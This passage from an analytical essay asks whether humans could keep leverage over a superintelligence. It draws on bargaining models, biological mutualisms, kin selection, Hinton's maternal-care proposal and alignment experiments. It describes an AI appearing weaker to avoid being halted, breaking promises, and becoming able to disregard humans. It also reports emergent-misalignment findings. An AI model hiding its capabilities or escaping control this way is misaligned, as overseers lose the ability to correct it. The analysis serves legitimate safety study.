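- If they keep the peace, they get at most 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to them, so the AI could give them almost nothing.

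So people fight, although the war destroys 40 units. The AI can expect only 40 units from a war (0.3 × 200 − 20). Both sides would do better if people took everything this year and the AI gave them 30 units next year, leaving people with 130 and the AI with 70. But by then the AI would have no reason to give them anything.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the contract rights they propose avoid this problem because trade creates new value. Trade can prevent the war. If it added 30 units to this year's total, people could get up to 130 by keeping the peace, which is more than the 120 they expect from fighting. But it would not raise their share next year, when the AI would be strong enough to dictate terms. Peace would let people survive without securing their later welfare.

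### Making commitments while people have leverage

Mohseni studies a version in which people's alternative to accepting a bad deal is to stop AI development rather than fight. In the first of two periods, people and the AI agree on how to divide resources. People can then preserve that agreement by halting the transition to a more capable, independent AI. If they let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again, and by then the AI may need people less and have more bargaining power.

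Mohseni's example starts with an AI of capability 2 and independence 0.2. If the AI doesn't care about people, solving the model gives them about 62 per cent of the resources and a welfare of 0.84, well above the pre-AI baseline of 0.632. In the second period the AI's capability is 100, and people would lose 80 per cent of their baseline welfare if bargaining broke down. If the AI is fully independent by then, it offers them nothing and their welfare falls to about 0.13, so people who foresee this will halt the transition.

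If people halt the AI, it would produce about 0.8 units a period instead of up to 100. Because technology improves, people would need only about 19 per cent of the resources in the second period to be as well off as in the first. If the AI could commit to giving them that share, it would still produce about 81 units. The AI would therefore benefit from making the promise, and people would have no reason to halt if they could trust it. Mohseni proves that whenever the AI can commit to a later share, people halt only if no deal would leave one side better off without hurting the other.

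A moderate amount of care can make the problem worse. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power across a grid of cases and counted those in which people halt even though a binding promise would have been better:

| The AI's care for people (α) | Cases in which people halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

At α = 0.8, the AI cares enough to give people all the resources in the first period, when its capability is low. People then have more to lose, and the same care is too weak to protect them once the AI could produce 50 times as much from each unit of resources. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, but they show why good treatment by a weak AI alone would not justify letting it become strong.

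People also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI then benefits from appearing weaker, as long as the expected benefit outweighs the burden of hiding. For example, if continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch concealment half the time, hiding is worthwhile when the burden is less than 50. An AI that cares about people has the same incentive, because it too wants to continue. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

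Mohseni concludes that people should build ways of binding AI to future terms while they can still halt it. Those terms have to be bargained for, and people will get better ones while they have leverage. This is sound advice, but it depends on people being able to act together to stop AI development, and the rivalry between countries that Binder describes makes that doubtful. It also leaves open what would hold an AI to the terms, since an AI gives up very little by making a promise it can later break.

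Assadi discusses a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He presents it as a way for AIs to cooperate with one another, but warns that one party could hide a back door in it or that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it. People bargaining with a superintelligence would be the less sophisticated party. Mohseni argues more generally that once people have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. People would then have to trust that the enforcing AI cared about them, or that the constraint had made the AI aligned. Early commitments could still help if people used their leverage to get the enforcing AI or the constraint right, by insisting on inspecting AIs and testing their goals before giving up the power to halt them.

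### States and economies that stop needing people

Courts and governments might also serve people less well once they stopped needing them. As Mohseni reports, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. They expect automation to end this, even if no AI rebels. A firm that needs staff has to offer them tolerable pay, and a government that needs workers' taxes has to keep them productive. If machines did the work and generated the tax revenue, firms and governments could neglect people and lose much less.

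Binder made a similar point about rulers who live on oil revenue, and a 2001 study by Michael Ross, which Mohseni cites, supports it. The evidence from oil states supports the claim about governments better than the claim about cultures. It also matters for the other proposals, because Hanson's pensioners and Salib and Goldstein's traders all need someone to enforce their rights. If the courts answered mainly to whoever ran the machines, people could keep their legal rights but find them hard to use.

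Assadi addresses the same worry in his post, though he does not mention Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that property would stay secure even if people became "pure rentiers", because the powerful would still need stable property rules. He may be right about owners. But a government could fully protect their property while ignoring what its citizens voted for, and it would owe nothing to people without property. Owners might still live well, as Barnett expects, but they would have lost political control.

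Pensions give some reason to think that promises can outlast dependence. Many states spend heavily on people who will never work again, so usefulness cannot be the only thing that makes a government look after its citizens. However, pensioners can vote, and they have working children who expect pensions of their own. Under full automation, those children would no longer have jobs. People could still vote, but voting would protect them only while those who controlled the machines and the police obeyed the result.

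If AIs remained tools with no goals of their own, they could carry out whatever voters decided, but everyone else would depend on the people who controlled the tools. An official who wants to ignore an election today needs thousands of soldiers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If obedient machines did those jobs, the official would no longer need their cooperation.

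## What biology shows about partnerships between unequal species

Plants, fungi, bacteria and animals cooperate without laws or promises, and some of their partnerships have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. A mutualism is a relationship between two species that leaves both better off than they would be without each other. Most plants take up nutrients with the help of fungi or bacteria on their roots, and reef corals live on sugars from algae inside their tissue. The partners often differ greatly in size and power, so these relationships are an obvious place to look for evidence that people could live alongside a superintelligence.

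### The case for expecting partnership

Richards and colleagues argue that natural selection generally leads species to cooperate, often to the benefit of both. They expect the same between people and AI, at least while AI depends on people. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

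They say that when one species does cause another's extinction, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the climate or the other species' habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI.

The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent or hostile, since plants are neither. The other two routes don't require a wish to exterminate anything either. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last ones by about 1768. The hunters wanted meat and fat, and had nothing to gain from the animal's extinction.

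Richards and colleagues add that they know of no species except humans that has wiped out a less intelligent one. This is weak comfort, because humans are the closest precedent for a superintelligence. Humans are the only species whose intelligence lets them rebuild their surroundings to suit themselves, and they have wiped out hundreds of species since 1500.

Changing the habitat may be the most worrying route in the long run, because machines and people do well in such different conditions. People need breathable air, fresh water and mild temperatures, while machines need none of these and have metal parts that oxygen corrodes. An AI that controlled its own environment could make the planet unfit for people just by making it better for computers.

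A second argument for optimism counts how encounters between strong and weak species usually turn out. Most of them end peacefully, in one of these ways:

- **Mutualism.** Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. The monkeys seem to help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves may keep other predators away.
- **Avoidance.** People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but it is much cheaper to swim somewhere else.
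- **Indifference.** People have no dealings with most plankton and pay them no attention.

On this view, greater capability doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, because it makes avoidance and cooperation cheaper as well as killing.

But most of the species in this count have nothing that people want. Plankton are safe with indifferent people because people seldom need the water they live in, but orangutans are in danger because people want to grow oil palms where their forests stand. An AI with open-ended goals would want people's land and electricity, so orangutans are the better comparison. The stronger party can also use more as it becomes more capable. People left most of the rainforest standing when they had stone axes, but not once they had chainsaws and world markets for timber and palm oil.

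Wolves and geladas do not rely on goodwill either. The one time researchers saw a wolf seize an infant gelada, the other monkeys made the wolf drop the infant and drove it away. They then kept it from coming back, so it lost the easier hunting it had among them.

### Sanctions

Biologists use the word "sanction" for a loss imposed on a partner that takes too much. The best-known example involves rhizobia, bacteria that live in small lumps called nodules on the roots of soybeans, peas and other legumes. The bacteria "fix" nitrogen, turning it from a gas in the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return.

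Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. A plant usually hosts several strains, so one that stopped fixing nitrogen would save that energy and still live off a plant that the others kept healthy. Natural selection should therefore favour such strains, which biologists call "cheats" without implying intent. Legumes cannot reliably keep cheats out of their roots.

Rhizobia may fix nitrogen because plants withhold support from nodules that supply little of it. West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, presented this as the alternative to two explanations that they argued against using mathematical models. One was that rhizobia gain from fixing nitrogen because a healthier plant has more to give them, and the other was that a healthier plant leaks more food to their relatives in the nearby soil.

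Kiers then led an experiment, published in 2003, that forced normal rhizobia to cheat. The team surrounded some soybean nodules with ordinary air and others with a mixture of 80 per cent argon and 20 per cent oxygen. The second group had almost no nitrogen to fix, so its output fell to about 1 per cent of normal. Both groups contained the same strain, which ruled out genetic differences between the bacteria as the cause of any difference in how they fared. The team did this at three scales:

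- They compared 11 pairs of whole plants, three months after planting.
- They divided the roots of 12 plants between two chambers, one with air and one with the argon mixture, for five weeks.
- They enclosed two equal-sized nodules on the same plant, one in each gas, for ten days, and ran this experiment six times.

At every scale, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen grew to smaller numbers, and their reproductive success fell by about half. In the single-nodule experiment, oxygen inside the non-fixing nodules had dropped within 48 hours and the nodules were letting less of it in, so the plants probably imposed the sanction by restricting oxygen. A shortage of nitrogen is unlikely to have limited the bacteria's growth, since the team calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given them enough to quadruple their numbers in ten days.

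The experiment is strong evidence that soybeans respond to cheating, but it used only one strain in each nodule. In the field, a cheating strain may share a nodule with one that fixes nitrogen and so escape some of the penalty. Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are still common in some soils. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a later review, calls it "less clear" whether legumes actively penalise nodules that fix nitrogen poorly.

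In a companion model, also called *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues show that a plant benefits from sending more resources to the partners that give it more, so sanctions do not require the plant to act for the common good.

The plant can impose this penalty because it controls the oxygen supply and can detect which nodules are supplying nitrogen. The bacteria have no similar control over the plant. People are in the plant's position today, since they can cut off a data centre's electricity. If an AI ran the power stations and farms, the positions would be reversed.

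### Partner choice

An animal can also discourage cheating by leaving partners that cheat. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish (clients), but they prefer to bite off the clients' nutritious mucus. A client that roams widely can go to another cleaner if it gets bitten, and cleaners tend to serve such clients first. Clients with small territories have only one cleaner within reach and often have to wait.

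Being able to choose partners therefore helps the side that has alternatives. If many AIs competed for people's cooperation, people would be like the roaming clients. With a single superintelligence and 8 billion people, the AI would be the side with alternatives. Mohseni points out that partner choice and sanctions both work only if one side can withhold something the other needs, so neither would protect people who had nothing the AI needed.

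### Having a stake in a partner

Some help doesn't depend on sanctions or the threat of leaving. A tree grows leaves to feed itself, but the leaves also shade the animals underneath. Biologists say these animals have a stake in the tree, because they benefit from helping it survive even though it cannot notice or return their help.

The biologist Gilbert Roberts put this into a simple rule in 2005. As Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, state it, helping pays when

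sb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake, or how much the helper gains for each unit the recipient gains. Suppose a fruit grower gains 20 cents for every dollar of benefit to a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard. The grower's stake is 0.2. Spending $15 on help that is worth $100 to the beekeeper then pays, because 0.2 × 100 is 20. The rule generalises Hamilton's rule, in which shared genes take the place of the stake.

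In its simplest form, the argument from dependence is that an AI that needs people has a stake in keeping them alive and well. But a stake can be one-sided, and it can change. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) explains that it can also be negative, when one party's success comes at the other's expense. An AI could have a positive stake in people because they make repairs and a negative one because they occupy land, and the negative stake could outweigh the positive one even while the repairs were still useful.

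A partner's stake in the other's survival also shrinks when the other becomes replaceable. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models two partners who cooperate repeatedly. If each gains 2 per round and there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, they can expect ten rounds, worth 20 to each. Suppose help would raise one partner's chance of surviving a round from 90 to 100 per cent. If that partner were irreplaceable, the help would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the other.

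If the helper had a 50 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement for the partner in trouble, the help would be worth only 1. At 90 per cent it would be worth 0.2, and if a replacement were certain it would be worth nothing, even though the partner would be no less productive than before. Barclay also cites experiments in which people were less willing to save a cooperative partner when a good alternative was available.

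A helper can have more to lose by refusing when others are watching. Suppose the partner and the possible replacement would both see a refusal and stop cooperating because of it. The helper would then lose the whole 20 by refusing, so it should be willing to give up as much as 20 to help. An AI might treat people well for this reason while other AIs, or people whose work it still needed, were watching. It would lose that reason once it no longer gained anything from the observers' cooperation, or if other AIs did not mind how it treated people.

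An AI's generosity might show people that it values them. In Barclay and colleagues' model, helping is a trustworthy signal because it is worthwhile only for helpers who have a stake in the recipient and will therefore reciprocate its trust. But the more a helper could gain from betrayal, the more it must sacrifice for the signal to be trustworthy. If a superintelligence could gain 1,000 units by betraying people, giving up 10 to help them would be weak evidence that it valued them.

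### How partnerships break down

*Mutualisms in a changing world (2010)* lists several ways a mutualism can end: the relationship can become antagonistic, a species can switch to a new partner, or it can abandon the partnership altogether. In a 2006 review of evidence from evolutionary family trees, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms found that mutualists had turned into parasites relatively rarely and seemed to have returned to living independently more often. Mohseni cites their review for the point that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

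Plants and the fungi on their roots provide the best large-scale evidence. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi supply plants with soil nutrients in return for food, in one of the oldest known partnerships between species. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate times that seed plants completely lost this partnership. These losses were stable only when the plants had gained other root partners or evolved another way to get nutrients.

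Twenty-five breakdowns are very few for a group with hundreds of thousands of living species and a history of more than 300 million years, so dependence can hold a partnership together for an extremely long time. But it does so only while there is no substitute, and an AI could look for one deliberately, while the plants found theirs through chance mutation.

Losing a partner is not always a disaster. A fungus that loses one host may still have others. For people, the danger would be that the AI no longer needed them but still had a use for their land and energy, which is roughly what happened to working horses.

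### Mitochondria

Mitochondria, which release energy from food in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, are perhaps the most successful junior partners in the history of life. They descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago.

Free-living relatives of those bacteria have thousands of genes, whereas human mitochondria have 37. Mitochondria lost most of their other genes or transferred them to the cell's nucleus, which now holds the instructions for more than 1,000 proteins that mitochondria use. A mitochondrion therefore cannot leave its host, which supplies proteins it needs to grow and divide. Cells also break down mitochondria that work badly. Mohseni notes that the transfer of genes put the host in control.

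Mitochondria have survived, but they can no longer live on their own. The transfer of their genes to the host cell resembles chipmakers selling their know-how to AI companies, since in both cases the weaker partner gives up something it needed to act alone and can no longer withhold it. Animal and plant cells still needed mitochondria for energy after taking their genes, but an AI that had absorbed people's expertise might not need people for anything.

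Some conflict remains even between mitochondria and their host cells. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through their seeds, not their pollen, and in some species mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds. Plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

### A cell that lost its mitochondria

*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism whose relatives live in animal guts. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues sequenced the genome of one from a chinchilla and reported in 2016 that it had no mitochondria. It was the first organism with a cell nucleus found to lack them completely.

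The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* probably lost their mitochondria in stages. Guts contain little oxygen, so these ancestors had already come to get their energy without mitochondria. Many microbes in such places still keep small remnants of mitochondria because these help make iron–sulphur clusters, which many essential proteins need. An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that let it make the clusters elsewhere in the cell. The mitochondrion then had no essential function, and the lineage lost it.

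Karnkowska and colleagues inferred this order of events by comparing the organism with its relatives, since nobody can observe the loss. The case is very unusual, because the great majority of organisms with a nucleus still have mitochondria or remnants of them. But it shows that more than a billion years of living together did not protect the weaker partner once the host had a substitute for everything that partner did.

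In biology, a partner can also keep its place after losing most of its jobs, as long as one essential job remains. People who did only the last 1 per cent of an AI's work would be in the same position, and a small technical advance could end their protection suddenly.

### Domesticated animals

Domesticated animals also depend on a much more capable partner. Mohseni cites Melinda Zeder's 2015 account of domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care.

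Judged by numbers, domestication has been a success for dogs and cattle. There are hundreds of millions of dogs but only a few hundred thousand wolves. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Biologists usually measure how well a species is doing by its fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, so they can count both animals' relationships with humans as mutualisms.

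Fitness is a poor measure of what people hope for from AI, because a mutualism in the biologist's sense could leave people numerous and miserable. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but farmers typically kill those raised for meat at about six weeks old, when they could have lived for years. Breeders have made these birds grow so fast that many have trouble walking. The species has multiplied, but few people would say that the birds are free or live well. Mohseni therefore measures how well people fare by their welfare rather than their numbers.

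Some optimists argue that domestication need not be a catastrophe, and many pets do live well. A Bengal cat, for example, no longer has to hunt and may live better than its wild ancestors did. But farmers depend much more on their chickens than owners depend on their cats, and the cats live better because their owners are fond of them. If people became the domesticated partner, their welfare would also depend on the other partner's fondness for them. Even the best-kept cat does not decide whether it will breed or where it will live.

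### When the slower partner gets more

Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2003 that when two species share the gains from a mutualism, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share. They called this the Red King effect. People change slowly and AI systems change fast, so the effect might favour people in a partnership with AI.

In a simplified example, members of two species meet in pairs, and each either demands a large share or accepts a small one. If one demands and the other accepts, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both accept, each gets 2. If both demand, the partnership fails and each gets 0.

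Suppose 60 per cent of each species make demands. An individual that demands gets an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and one that accepts gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. Accepting therefore spreads in both species, but sooner in the one that evolves faster. Once fewer than half of the fast species make demands, members of the slow species do better by demanding. The slow species ends up demanding and gets 3, while the fast one accepts and gets 1.

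Slowness helps a species only when both species start out demanding too much. If only 40 per cent of each make demands at the start, demanding yields a payoff of 1.8 and accepting yields 1.6, so the fast species becomes demanding first and the slow one has to give in.

Even then, the effect applies poorly to an agent that can plan. The slower species benefits because the faster one adapts to its partners' current behavior, without foreseeing that they would give way if it held out. A superintelligence could foresee this and hold out while people gave way, or make itself unable to back down. Either strategy could give it the advantage of being slow while it still thought fast. The model also assumes that both sides get nothing if both make demands. An AI that could produce almost as much without people would lose little by refusing to give way.

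### What species cannot do

Species do not plan ahead, negotiate or redesign themselves. Natural selection favours whatever works now, so it cannot preserve a partner because it might be useful later, or prepare for a time when the partner is no longer useful. An AI could do either. It might keep people alive in case they became useful, but it would need only some people for that, and it might decide that records of human knowledge were enough.

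People can negotiate with an AI, which rhizobia, the bacteria that fix nitrogen in legume roots, cannot do with their host plant. But an agent that can negotiate can also deceive, and a superintelligence would probably be better than people at both.

An AI differs from biological partners most in its ability to redesign itself. *Monocercomonoides* could not deliberately acquire the bacterial genes that made its mitochondria unnecessary. An AI that found its dependence on people inconvenient could design robots to do their work, and this might take years instead of millions of years. How long biological partnerships last is therefore poor evidence of how long an AI would need people.

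Richards and colleagues' claim that natural selection tends to produce mutualism also depends on a process that people and a superintelligence may not go through. Selection shapes a partnership over many generations, as large numbers of individuals with slightly different traits succeed or fail. A single superintelligence that became dominant within a few years would not have gone through that process with people.

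People also have foresight. Unlike a fungus, which cannot notice or respond when its host is evolving a substitute for it, people can track which of their jobs AI still cannot do and, while AI still needs them, decide which of those jobs to hand over.

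## Whether a shared origin would make an AI care about people

Animals often help relatives who can give them nothing in return. If sharing an origin with people affected an AI in the same way, it might protect them even after they had lost all their leverage. A "shared origin" can mean three different things:

- **Biological descent.** Two organisms inherit copies of the same genes from a common ancestor.
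- **Being made by people.** People design an AI, build it and choose how to train it.
- **Learning from people.** An AI gets its knowledge, and perhaps some of its values, from human writing.

An AI has no genes, so only the second and third literally apply to it. But we can see what an AI would be missing from biologists' explanation of why shared descent makes animals help each other.

### Hamilton's rule

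A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if the animal loses by helping, because the relatives may carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put this into a rule in 1964. Natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

where b and c are the benefit and the cost, as in Roberts's rule about stakes, but counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, takes the place of the stake. It is how much more likely two animals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population.

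Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three more. Selection favours helping because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gives up. If she helped a cousin instead, relatedness would be 0.125 and the result only 0.375, so selection would work against it. A person and an AI have a relatedness of 0, so the result is 0 however large the benefit, and kin selection would never favour an AI that gave up even a little to help people.

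Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that kin selection would instead make AIs "nepotistic toward one another". Preserving people would not help an AI spread its own information, but preserving similar AIs would. In a population of mostly different models, two copies of the same model would have a relatedness close to 1. A tendency to help copies could then spread even if it helped the recipient only slightly more than it harmed the helper.

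Kin selection happens only when relatedness is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. Hendrycks reverses this and writes that the ratio must be greater than relatedness. In the example of the two sisters, the ratio is 1/3 and relatedness is 0.5. On his wording, selection would favour helping strangers over sisters. His conclusion still holds, because a relatedness of 0 is never greater than a positive ratio.

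Hendrycks adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as people treat cows. This is a fair warning about similarity, but under Hamilton's rule, shared DNA favors helping only when the help spreads one gene at the expense of another. Helping a cow doesn't do that for any human gene, even though people share a great deal of DNA with cows. The prediction of nepotism also depends on AIs undergoing natural selection, which he argues for separately. Developers who choose an AI's goals directly could train such loyalty into it or out of it.

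Calling AI humanity's child does not improve the argument much. A parent and child are equally related to each other, but among animals nearly all care goes from parent to child. The young have more breeding ahead of them, so helping them usually does more to spread shared genes. Many people look after their elderly parents, but in large part because of affection and social norms, which an AI would have to get from something other than a shared origin.

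### The other great apes

Humans are much more capable than their closest living relatives, so how they have treated those relatives is a rough test of whether kinship restrains the stronger party. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos about 6 or 7 million years ago, from those of gorillas a few million years earlier, and from those of orangutans about 15 million years ago.

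All of these relatives are now in danger, mainly because of people. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses how close species are to extinction, lists chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered, and both species of gorilla and all three species of orangutan as critically endangered, its last category before extinction in the wild. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years. People cleared the forest and also killed many of the animals for food or because they raided crops.

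The best reply to this comparison is that some people make sacrifices to protect weaker relatives. Around 1980, only about 250 mountain gorillas remained in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Rangers and vets have protected them since then, and many rangers have died doing so. The total population, including a second group in Uganda, has passed 1,000, and the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from critically endangered to endangered in 2018.

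People protect gorillas, but it is less clear that they do so because gorillas are relatives. People have also made great efforts to save giant pandas and humpback whales, which are much more distant kin. Protecting gorillas brings in money, since Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for a permit to visit them. Hamilton's rule does not explain why people would help another species. Many campaigners do appeal to the similarity between apes and people, so kinship may still have some effect, but it works through people recognising the similarity and caring about it.

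Even the successful conservation of mountain gorillas is a modest precedent. About a thousand of them live in parks whose borders people drew. If an AI treated humanity as well as people treat these gorillas, the species would survive, but most people might not, and the survivors would not control their own future.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton's proposal relies on people having made the AI. In August 2025, he said the only example we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants AI to care about people the way a mother cares about her baby.

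He explained the mechanism in an interview that December, in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). He said that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and that she genuinely cares about the baby. Evolution put a huge amount of work into this, he said, and "We will build the mother like evolution built our mothers."

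Hinton does not expect an AI to care about people just because they made it. Hamilton's rule explains why mothers evolved to care for their babies, since a baby carries half its mother's genes. No such process has shaped an AI to care about people, so developers would have to build that care in. People's own origins also suggest that being made by something is not enough to make one care about it. Natural selection gave people a sex drive because sex spreads genes, but people who understand this still use contraception.

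Egan reports that Hinton said he was not clear on the technical method for building an AI that cares about people, only that researchers must work on it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether this work had begun, he replied "Not really". In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he complains that companies are racing to make the smartest AI and putting little effort into making it care.

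Hinton argues that the care would last. He told TMTPost that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code to stop caring but would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because the baby would suffer. This reasoning is sound for deliberate changes, because an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. But if training had given an AI the wrong goal, such as keeping people smiling, it would protect that goal just as firmly. The argument also doesn't cover accidental changes, such as those from further training. If an AI mother does turn on people, Hinton relies on the other AI mothers to restrain it.

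Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, thinks Hinton frames the problem wrongly. Egan quotes her as calling for AI that "preserves human dignity and human agency". Her objection is strong because a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get food and comfort by crying, but its mother decides where it lives and what happens to it. People in that position might be safe and well off, but they would not be free. Human mothers also usually prepare their children to live without them, and Hinton's analogy gives no reason to expect that an AI would do the same.

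Hinton's account of mothers also relies partly on hormones, which computers lack. An AI might not need them, since the weight it gives to human welfare when it acts would restrain it, whatever it feels. But the difference makes an AI's care harder to verify. Biologists know a good deal about what keeps a mammal attached to its young, whereas an AI might behave caringly for reasons that disappear when its situation changes.

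Parental care can also extend beyond kin. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun notes that humans and many other species protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that alignment researchers learn from people who raise children, including parents, babysitters and preschool teachers. These examples support the idea that care doesn't need shared genes, but they don't show that such care is reliable. A farmer's children may bottle-feed a lamb that the family later eats.

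### Teaching a small program to care

Balogh tested one way to build care into an AI, using a simulated world in which a few people sometimes get thirsty. A learning program can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. It must serve each request within two steps. If the water is poisoned, the program must replace it first.

Balogh proves that a program learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harm if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to people. Care therefore has to come from outside the program's objective. Balogh supplies it by having a teacher program train a separate measure, which scores each action by how much harm it would cause or make unavoidable. A veto then blocks actions that score too poorly.

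Mohseni models care as a weight on human welfare, so a large enough gain to the AI can outweigh it. The veto removes this weakness. Balogh shows that multiplying the program's own reward by a care score fails in the same way once the reward is large enough, while a veto holds however large the reward becomes. In tests that added a second world, where the program had to choose what to say to someone, the protected programs spoke without a harmful word in 270 episodes and caused no avoidable harm in 486.

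These results come from worlds small enough for Balogh to define every relevant kind of situation in advance (27 in the water world). Balogh did not test a program more capable than its teacher, and has no general result on whether a program would choose to keep its own veto. Hinton's argument requires that it would, and a superintelligence could look for ways around a veto it wanted to remove.

### What an AI inherits from human writing

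The argument from kinship is strongest when it is based on AI learning from people. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. To predict what people write, it has to learn a lot about what they believe, want and consider wrong. It could therefore pick up human values, which Hamilton's rule and a shared maker cannot provide.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about how the company wants its AI to think and behave, uses this idea. It describes Claude as something new that humans created and that the record of human civilisation has deeply shaped, and says Claude need not feel like an outsider or see humans and AIs as opposing camps. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so the passage is partly an attempt to make Claude fit this description. It is evidence of what Anthropic hopes for, but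 gives little indication of whether the attempt has worked.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose reply to Hinton appears in Lichtenberg, says that language models are "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, and are not beings themselves. He means this as a criticism, but some AI researchers describe the models similarly. In *The persona selection model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If they are right, an assistant's kindness draws on the kindness of the people and fictional characters in the model's training text.

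The main objection is that an AI could understand human values without holding them. A con artist understands trust and gratitude, and uses this to rob people. A model that can predict both a nurse's diary and a torturer's memoir has learned what both writers value, and pretraining alone doesn't determine whose values it will act on.

Human writing is full of hostility as well as kindness. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 language models sentence openings such as "We are" and compared how the models described their own group and other groups. Nearly all the models with only pretraining clearly favoured their own group and disparaged others. Some models with further training did too. An AI that has learned this habit from people might turn it against them if it came to think of AIs as "we". This is a good reason for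 Anthropic to discourage Claude from thinking in opposing camps.

### How training changes the inheritance

Recent experiments suggest that the text a model is pretrained on affects how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that were pretrained on different amounts of text about AI. The model trained on ordinary data chose misaligned actions in 45 per cent of the test scenarios. Adding many synthetic documents about AIs behaving well lowered this rate to 9 per cent, while adding documents about AIs behaving badly raised it. Later training to be a helpful assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

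This result supports a suggestion in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which compares training an AI to raising a child and calls for teaching it values from the start instead of adding them afterwards. The biggest improvement came from documents written for the purpose, so developers cannot rely on models inheriting values from ordinary human writing. The models were small by current standards, and choosing a good action in a described scenario is much easier than giving up something valuable in a real one.

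A small amount of later training can also bring out a much worse character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same.

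The team's control suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user's code, and had generalised from it. OpenAI researchers found further evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest when it read quotations from morally dubious characters, and showed that strengthening this pattern made the model misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

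So models do seem to inherit characters from human writing, but these include villains, and training can easily switch a model between them. This is encouraging while people control the training. But an AI that controlled its own training, or that someone trained for a selfish purpose, could lose the better character just as easily.

The inheritance may also matter less as AI improves. Hinton notes in Lichtenberg that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first imitated human experts and then far surpassed them by learning from games it generated itself. He expects language models to become much smarter in a similar way, by finding and fixing contradictions in what they already believe. If an AI learns mostly from its own reasoning and experiments, human writing will have done less to shape it. Early training could still have lasting effects, but nobody has tested whether they would survive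 that much further learning.

### Whether AIs favour each other

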